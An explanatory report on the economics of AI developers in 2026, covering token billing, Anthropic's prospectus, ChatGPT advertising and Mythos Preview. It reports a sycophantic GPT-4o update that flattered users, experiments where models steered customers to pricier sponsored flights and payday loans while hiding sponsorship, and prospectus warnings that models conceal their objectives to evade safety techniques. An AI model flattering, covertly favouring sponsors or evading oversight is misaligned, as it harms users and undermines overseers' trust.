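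The number of tokens a task needs depends partly on how the customer writes the request. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different written instructions for five programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Agents solved four of the five almost every time in nearly all conditions, so extra reasoning usually made no difference. On one of those four, however, agents given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. More structured instructions helped as much as more reasoning did, with agents succeeding 99.6% of the time.

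The same experiments show why raw token counts are a poor metric. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost at list prices for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Roughly 90% or more of the tokens were cached input. A leaderboard that counts cached text therefore ranks people largely by how often their agents reread the same files.

### Spending limits and price cuts

By early summer, companies were reconsidering their token use because of the bills. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in about four months (Quartz reported three) and capped employees at $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Microsoft cancelled its engineers' access to Claude Code and moved them to its own Copilot. Meta's technology chief told staff that token use alone was not a measure of impact. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that token costs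 at many large clients were doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers pays $4 million a month.

Individual programmers had a similar shock on June 1, when GitHub Copilot began charging by use. One person's bill went from about $50 to $3,000, according to a screenshot that Quartz describes. Many said they cancelled immediately.

Crystal Huang and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the press exaggerated the episode. They spoke to more than 50 customers and concluded that the excess at Meta and Uber came from poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere. Most had set budgets, from $250 per employee a month to tens of thousands of dollars, and some had changed the default model to a cheaper one. An aerospace manufacturer switched off Opus 4.8 after some employees spent their $250 in four days. Huang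 and colleagues also estimate that Meta accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business, so even a great deal of waste there would have added little to Anthropic's revenue. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, and its sample was not random, but the interviews help correct the impression left by stories about two or three famous firms.

Meanwhile, the average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Part of the drop came from price cuts, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and part from customers moving to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. OpenAI also halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*.

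Spending stalled even though customers kept using more tokens. Businesses on Ramp spent 42% more on tokens in July than in June, but only 1.5% more over August and September together. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending then rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. The average price per million tokens fell 21% that month. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29% more tokens. UA.News reports that spending rose faster, by 8.9%, in the month to October 23, so the stall may have been temporary.

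In Ramp's December data, Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Ramp's economists reasoned that agents working on their own would keep going at weekends, so they concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The fall could mean that companies stopped leaving agents to run all weekend, or that many more office workers began to use AI from Monday to Friday. Ramp's customers are more technology-minded than most American companies, so the data may not be representative.

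### Did customers correct the excess?

Companies largely corrected the excess themselves, and quickly. Many that had rewarded token use in the spring were capping it by the summer, without any regulator or developer telling them to. It helped that spending is concentrated. Ramp finds that 1% of companies account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few hundred finance departments can change the market. The median company on Ramp spends only $12 to $15 per employee a month on AI and probably had little excess to correct.

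They corrected their spending, but token use kept growing. Some of the growth is presumably useful work that became affordable at lower prices, and some may be the same waste at a lower price. Ramp's figures cannot separate the two, and neither can a spending cap. An engineer with a $1,500 limit can still spend it on projects that nobody needs, while a colleague with a good use for $3,000 has to ask permission.

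The episode suggests that developers have an incentive to sell more tokens but limited power to act on it with large customers. When those customers objected to their bills, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, and the customers moved to cheaper models. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's average price on Ramp fell 38% between the start of August and early September, and Anthropic's fell 22%. If the developers could have pushed customers to keep using more tokens, they would have had less need to compete on price.

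This is less reassuring about waste that customers cannot see, such as hidden reasoning that runs longer than a task requires. Caps limit how much employees ask for but have little effect on how many tokens a model uses per request.

Charging for results would deal with that more directly. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in September that she would "love" to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work. OpenAI would then pay for any tokens the work didn't need. It would also have a reason to use too few, and customers would have to check that the work was complete.

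## Anthropic's share prospectus: usage revenue against fixed computing bills

When customers cap their token use or move to cheaper models, a developer's revenue falls at once, but most of its computing bills stay the same. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives figures for both. The company published it on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results and the total the company has promised to spend.

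### Revenue from customers who can leave

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from businesses paying usage-based fees. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That was 47% more than in the second quarter, down from the previous quarter's growth of 144% reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

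Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This metric compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent earlier, usually a year before. At 900%, a group that spent $1 million a year ago now spends about $9 million, even counting customers who cut back or left. Most software companies would consider 120% good. Anthropic's total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months, so if both figures cover the same period, customers it already had a year ago account for roughly 70% of its revenue.

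The 900% increase is good evidence that customers wanted more of the product, but it doesn't show that they needed all of it. Some of the increase may come from the token leaderboards of early 2026, or from the extra tokens that Opus 4.7 produces from the same text. The increase could also reverse quickly. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of June, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet earned. That is less than Anthropic earned in the second quarter alone.

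Anthropic is trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. These contracts make padding less profitable, because a customer below its minimum pays the same however many tokens it uses. But they also give the customer a reason to use all the tokens it has paid for.

Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), which says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic.

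### What the tokens cost Anthropic

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. That makes the incentive to sell extra tokens stronger than the worked bill suggested. If serving a token costs Anthropic 15% of its list price instead of half, the extra $1.20 of output earns it about $1.02, not $0.60. The 15% figure is an average over all customers and excludes the cost of the research that produces the models.

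Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation programme. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

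Even so, computing costs grew faster than revenue. They came to $18.81 billion over nine months, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, roughly 76% more than in the second. Each dollar of computing brought in about $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.08. (The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic has issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and the charge records how much more those notes became worth as its valuation rose.)

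### Why the totals differ

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to $895 billion. The lowest figure is in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarizes Fortune's reading of the October prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft from September. The totals differ mostly because the documents have different dates and because only some totals include leased chips and contracts that Anthropic can still cancel.

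| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | UA.News, October | Agreements for computing capacity lasting 1 to 20 years, without a further $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| $475 billion | Kahn, October | Purchases of cloud computing, which rise to as much as $750 billion with leased chips |
| $518 billion | CNA, September | Minimum expected spending with six partners over a decade |
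| About $800 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | The outlet's own sum of contracts for chip capacity |
| $895.4 billion | CNN Chile, November | All purchase contracts and leases, including some signed after September 30; nearly all are for computing |

Only the last figure is Anthropic's own published total for all its commitments. The October prospectus left that total blank, so journalists added up the individual deals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that one such sum, MarketWatch's $807 billion, mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

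The same caution applies to the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves $681.6 billion on firmer terms. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March. But the total also excludes some likely spending under arrangements without fixed amounts, which National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion.

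According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036 and must pay Amazon any shortfall. If it used only $80 billion of computing over that time, it would owe another $30 billion for computing it hadn't used.

### When the bills fall due

Infobae and CNN Chile report that $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September 30. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $67.8 billion over those months, slightly less than it owes for computing.

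Anthropic could still pay the first year's $69.8 billion, because it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including that first year. The later years look harder, because the bills then average about $116 billion a year, 1.7 times annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.

Anthropic has projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Bills of $116 billion would take about 60% of that, close to the share that computing took in the third quarter. The commitments are therefore reasonable if revenue roughly triples by 2028, but they leave Anthropic badly short if revenue stays where it is. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue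 rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### How fixed bills create pressure to sell

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much customers will want. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty".

If the guess is too high and businesses on usage-based fees cut their use by 20%, Anthropic would lose $2.7 billion in revenue in a quarter like the third. This assumes those fees are still 80% of revenue, or about $13.6 billion. With costs unchanged, the operating loss would grow from $0.6 billion to about $3.3 billion.

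Some of the machines are now idle, but Anthropic still has to pay for them, so nearly all the revenue from each extra token adds to profit. A developer would profit most from raising the default effort level, or from putting off work that makes its models more concise, when it has idle machines like these.

Late in 2026, customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it had little to gain from padding. If demand fell, Anthropic could also stop renting its $5 billion of short-term computing, which would more than cover the $2.7 billion. It will have less room to do this as the long contracts replace short-term computing. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. It could also move idle machines to research, but that would bring in no money at first.

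Anthropic would owe more interest on one financing deal if its revenue didn't meet agreed conditions. It may pay for up to $42 billion of its chip leases with notes issued to the chip company Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses the conditions, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year.

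That is small compared with $69.8 billion of bills, though the cheap shares would also dilute other investors. The clause matters for safety because, if its conditions depend on revenue alone, a shortfall caused by holding back a dangerous model would cost Anthropic as much as one caused by customers leaving. There is no evidence that the clause has influenced a decision about a model.

### What a price cut requires

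A developer with unused capacity can also lower its prices to attract more work. Revenue is price times tokens sold, so if the price falls by a fraction *d*, customers must buy 1/(1 − *d*) times as many tokens to keep revenue level. They must buy 25% more tokens after a 20% price cut, and five times as many after an 80% cut.

If revenue stays level while token use grows, profit falls, because the extra tokens cost money to generate. The last column of this table uses an assumed, constant serving cost per token of 15% of the original price.

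| Price cut | Tokens needed for the same revenue | Tokens needed for the same profit after serving costs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many | 1.31 times as many |
| 40% | 1.67 times as many | 1.89 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times as many | 17 times as many |

The 20% cut matches Anthropic's price cut on its top models, and the 80% cut matches OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic described its September cuts as "preserving our margins", which implies that its cost per token also fell. If cost falls by the same percentage as price, the middle column applies to profit as well.

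Customers respond to lower prices. On Ramp, token use rose in October by slightly more than the 27% needed to make up for that month's fall in prices. A developer whose bills are rising needs a larger increase than that. To pay $116 billion a year with prices 40% lower, Anthropic would have to sell nearly three times as many tokens as in the third quarter, and that would cover only its computing. It could sell that many without padding answers if businesses found enough new work for Claude, but the less work they find, the stronger its incentive to pad.

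### What investors read about the danger

Anthropic devotes more than 90 pages of the prospectus, nearly a third of it, to risks. Long lists of risks are common in prospectuses, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It is more unusual for a company to tell investors, as Anthropic does, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

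Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, and a misbehaving model could undermine that work. The insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

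Anthropic also warns investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It says safeguards may slow its gains in capability, and it had already delayed some training that year for security reasons. Investors therefore know that safety work may cost them money, but not how much.

Much of the press found this startling. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes a company that warns investors it will be "playing with fire". A Reuters article in The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, calls it a paradox that Anthropic wants to make AI safer by building more powerful AI, while warning that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously.

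Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had almost the opposite reaction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models mostly as ordinary engineering. He also thinks it understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he accepts that several of Anthropic's safety decisions did cost it a substantial amount, though he suspects that other considerations forced some of them.

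Both readings seem fair, because they start from different expectations. A warning about human extinction is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and an investor who read only that the technology "could pose" such a risk would probably not guess odds that high. If Mowshowitz is right, this also counts a little against the idea that Anthropic uses fear to attract investors, since a company doing that would have had reason to make the warning more frightening.

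The risk section is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, though, because it also protects the company from lawsuits. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out an important fact. A company that described the danger in advance can reply that buyers knew about it. Courts are also less likely to find a hopeful forecast misleading if it comes with specific warnings. A lawyer would therefore advise Anthropic to mention extinction whether or not its executives worry about it.

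This protection has limits. A company can still mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. A warning to shareholders also does not protect the company against a claim from someone outside it who was harmed by a model.

### The listing, and OpenAI's figures

Anthropic aimed to list its shares on Nasdaq in the week of November 16, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Reports suggested it could raise up to $100 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

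OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and has not published a prospectus, so figures for its finances are much less certain. Reports in 2026 put its run rate at $50 billion and at nearly $70 billion. The higher figure comes from Axios, which relied on unnamed sources. The figures may differ partly because they cover different dates and define run rate differently. Anthropic calculates its own run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure substantially. OpenAI may use another method.

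OpenAI's commitments also appear larger. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) put them at $1.4 trillion, which would equal 28 years of revenue at a run rate of $50 billion, or 20 years at $70 billion. Anthropic's $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total is from December 2025 and may include avoidable spending.

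The same article reported that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of its projected revenue that year. Such forecasts quickly become outdated. At the time, Anthropic projected that it would turn a profit in 2028, but it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026.

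## Subscriptions and advertising: ChatGPT's flattering update and paid placement

Most people who use ChatGPT pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so OpenAI has little reason to pad their answers. But OpenAI still needs people to like ChatGPT, because subscribers can cancel. In April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's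 earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's use of its customers' ratings was part of the cause. Late in training, a model writes answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI scores them with reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

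People can like an answer and give it a thumbs-up even if it doesn't help them. For example, someone who asks whether to quit their job tomorrow may well prefer encouragement to a list of reasons to wait.

OpenAI then compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and usage patterns. The results were good, but OpenAI had trained the model partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in this test too.

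The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The numbers were favourable despite the testers' impressions, and OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

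By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but less with flattery they keep enjoying. Users who stay satisfied for months are also the ones who keep their subscriptions.

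### Did OpenAI want people to stay longer?

The two accounts show that OpenAI rewarded user approval in training, looked at usage patterns in testing and overrode its testers' doubts because users were pleased. Neither mentions a target for daily visits or time spent, or says that revenue played a part. The claim that OpenAI allowed the flattery because flattered people come back is therefore an inference.

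The inference is plausible, since usage data would have shown OpenAI whether people came back. But a company that wanted a flattering model for commercial reasons would probably have tried to keep it for more than four days, perhaps in a milder form. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI relied on a measure of approval because it was available and usually informative. That is still a problem for customers, because the measure also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, and staff had less reason to question good results than bad ones.

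Later reporting on OpenAI's priorities doesn't settle the matter. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" on December 2, 2025. The company directed resources to improving ChatGPT's core functions and postponed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. Advertising was delayed by about six weeks. OpenAI was evidently willing to put off new revenue to improve ChatGPT, but it can be hard to tell whether a change makes the product better or just more engaging.

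### Advertising and the promises around it

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults on its free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence answers, and that it labels them and keeps them separate from answers. It says it does not sell conversations to advertisers or show advertisements next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

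The main argument for advertising is that it helps pay for free access. Running ChatGPT is expensive, and most of its users don't pay. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI figures of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. OpenAI says advertising lets it offer non-subscribers a better model with fewer limits. This seems a serious argument, since many people would otherwise have a worse free product or none. But free users who opt out of advertisements to protect their privacy get fewer free messages a day, as OpenAI's *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026) explains.

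Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, the day the test began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she explained her decision in a New York Times essay. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate them. Futurism quotes her as writing, "I don't believe ads are immoral or unethical."

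The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* takes Hitzig's central point to be that she does not trust OpenAI to keep its own rules. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she compared the company to Facebook, which once promised users control over their data. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recounts that Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, and that a quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people. Hitzig's argument is a prediction, and the pressure she describes would grow with the business, so good behaviour by OpenAI in the first year would not refute it.

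### Anthropic's campaign

Anthropic had already made the issue a selling point. On February 4, it promised to keep Claude free of advertising and launched a Super Bowl campaign that cost millions of dollars, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. The ads had titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception", according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, and the slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

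Anthropic argues that advertising would reward engagement over usefulness and erode trust, according to BestMediaInfo's *Anthropic vows Claude will stay ad-free, takes aim at ad-led AI assistants*. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* also claims that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The incentive that matters is Anthropic's, since Claude earns nothing either way and Anthropic makes more money when businesses use more tokens. The post was a sales message that criticized a rival's conflict of interest without mentioning Anthropic's own.

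The promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026) reports that Anthropic may consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices to widen access, but these would do little for people who can't pay at all. Still, a public promise is awkward to break, and customers can easily see whether Anthropic keeps this one.

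### The advertising business in late 2026

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers, less than 200 days after launch. By then OpenAI had expanded the programme to several other countries and was opening direct sales in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. In October it announced a test in the United States of image advertisements beside pictures that ChatGPT generates. RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

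Advertisers may be less enthusiastic than that growth suggests. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, a few days before the announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that the advertisements weren't performing. The $1 billion is only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, even on the lower of the two estimates of its run rate. It comes to less than a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion weekly users, though many of them see no advertisements. For now, OpenAI can therefore keep its promises without giving up much revenue. Digiday expects the real test to come when the business struggles to reach its $2.5 billion revenue target.

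PPC Land reports an initial price for ChatGPT advertisements of about $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view, which would buy 3,000 output tokens (about 2,250 words) at the list price of Opus 5.5. OpenAI's costs are different, but a single advertisement could probably more than pay for an ordinary reply. An extra conversation that loses money on a flat subscription can then make money on the free plan. OpenAI's promise not to maximize time spent does not fully address this incentive, because advertisers pay by the view or click, not by the minute. A free user who opens ten short conversations a day may bring in more revenue than one who stays for an hour.

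OpenAI has also changed how it chooses advertisements. In February it said it would show the most relevant advertiser first if several matched a conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system in which a custom language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs an auction. An auction can still favour relevance, but it gives OpenAI a reason to care how much each advertiser will pay.

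This does not show that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and Adblock Plus, which has a commercial interest in criticizing advertisements, describes ChatGPT's ads as sitting below the answer in its *Ads in AI Report 2026* (2026). But trust is a poor measure of independence, because people may not notice when an answer favours a sponsor. In *Ads that Talk Back*, an experiment with 179 participants, people struggled to spot product placements woven into a chatbot's replies. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* adds that users can't check for subtle changes without access to OpenAI's training data and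 methods.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a company asks them to favour sponsors. In the April version of the paper, which they revised in August, they had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. They told each model to favour certain airlines, with instructions such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", and asked it to recommend one of two flights from New York to Mumbai. The sponsored ticket cost between 1,200 and 1,500, and the other between 500 and 699.

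xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. The paper's summary describes this flight as almost twice as expensive as the alternative, but it is more than double the price when comparing the midpoints of the two price ranges. A large majority of the models often recommended it, and did so more for customers with well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeons, than for fast-food workers or single parents. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points for the well-off customers and fell by an average of 9 points for the poorer ones, although the fall was not statistically significant.

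To separate the influences on a model's choice, the researchers varied the customer's wealth and the website's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary tickets, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A high *α* means that the model favours the sponsor regardless of the money involved. A high *β* means that it recommends the sponsor less often when the extra cost is large for that customer, and a high *γ* means that it does so more often when the website earns more. Almost all the models had a moderate to high *α*, and most responded to the customer's wealth. Their response to commission was less consistent, perhaps because some already recommended the sponsor so often that there was little room for an increase. A plain instruction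 to favour sponsors was therefore enough to influence the models, even without information about the sums involved.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 still brought up the more expensive sponsored flight in up to 94% of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the sponsored one concealed its sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which did well on several other measures, concealed it at least 95% of the time.

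The most troubling result concerned payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The researchers told models to promote two payday lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a customer ask for help with an urgent money problem. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans, while the other models in this test did so at least 60% of the time. When a customer asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Claude also advertised a study service in 25% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did.

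These experiments don't show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. The researchers told the models to promote sponsors, whereas OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers. It is also not very surprising that a model told to recommend a brand does so. Most real conversations offer more than two options, and a real booking site would risk losing customers who noticed that they had paid double. The models tested are also no longer current.

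The results are more relevant to other companies that build chatbots on these models, since an airline or a lender can write such an instruction. They also suggest that users depend mainly on the company's policy for protection, because most of the models would not refuse if the policy changed. When Wu and colleagues told models to act solely in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

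Customers can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token request for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table makes it hard to overlook that one flight costs twice as much as another. The paper makes an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, where it says neither educating users nor comparison websites would solve the problem. Customers also have to suspect a recommendation before they think to ask for a table.

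### What each way of charging rewards

Changing the revenue model would therefore change the conflict of interest without removing it. A developer that charges for usage gains from higher volume, but its customers can compare the bill with the finished work, and some finance departments capped token spending in 2026. When a developer instead earns money from advertising, it gains from holding users' attention, and free users of ChatGPT have no bill to check and no equivalent of a finance department to set limits. They may make a worse purchase or spend an hour they would rather have spent elsewhere, and may never connect either with the advertisement.

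Under flat fees, a developer profits by keeping subscribers at low cost, so its most profitable customers are those who pay every month and hardly use the product. This gives the developer an incentive to cut back on reasoning where subscribers won't notice. Flattery can also help keep subscribers without adding to costs, because agreeing with someone takes no more tokens than correcting them.

Flattery could also raise revenue for a developer that charges by the token, since it too wants customers to like its model. The effect is probably weaker with programmers, who find out whether the model's praise was deserved when they run the code. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave their marriage can't test the advice this way and may not learn for years that it was bad.

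## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge that warnings are marketing

Many critics who say that safety warnings work as advertising had Claude Mythos Preview in mind. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

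Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models at the time. At those prices, the task in the worked bill would have cost $17.50.

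Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous output. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

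Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass questions about hacking and most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Both models cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the worked task came to $7. Those prices were double Opus's and made Fable 5 Anthropic's most expensive general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

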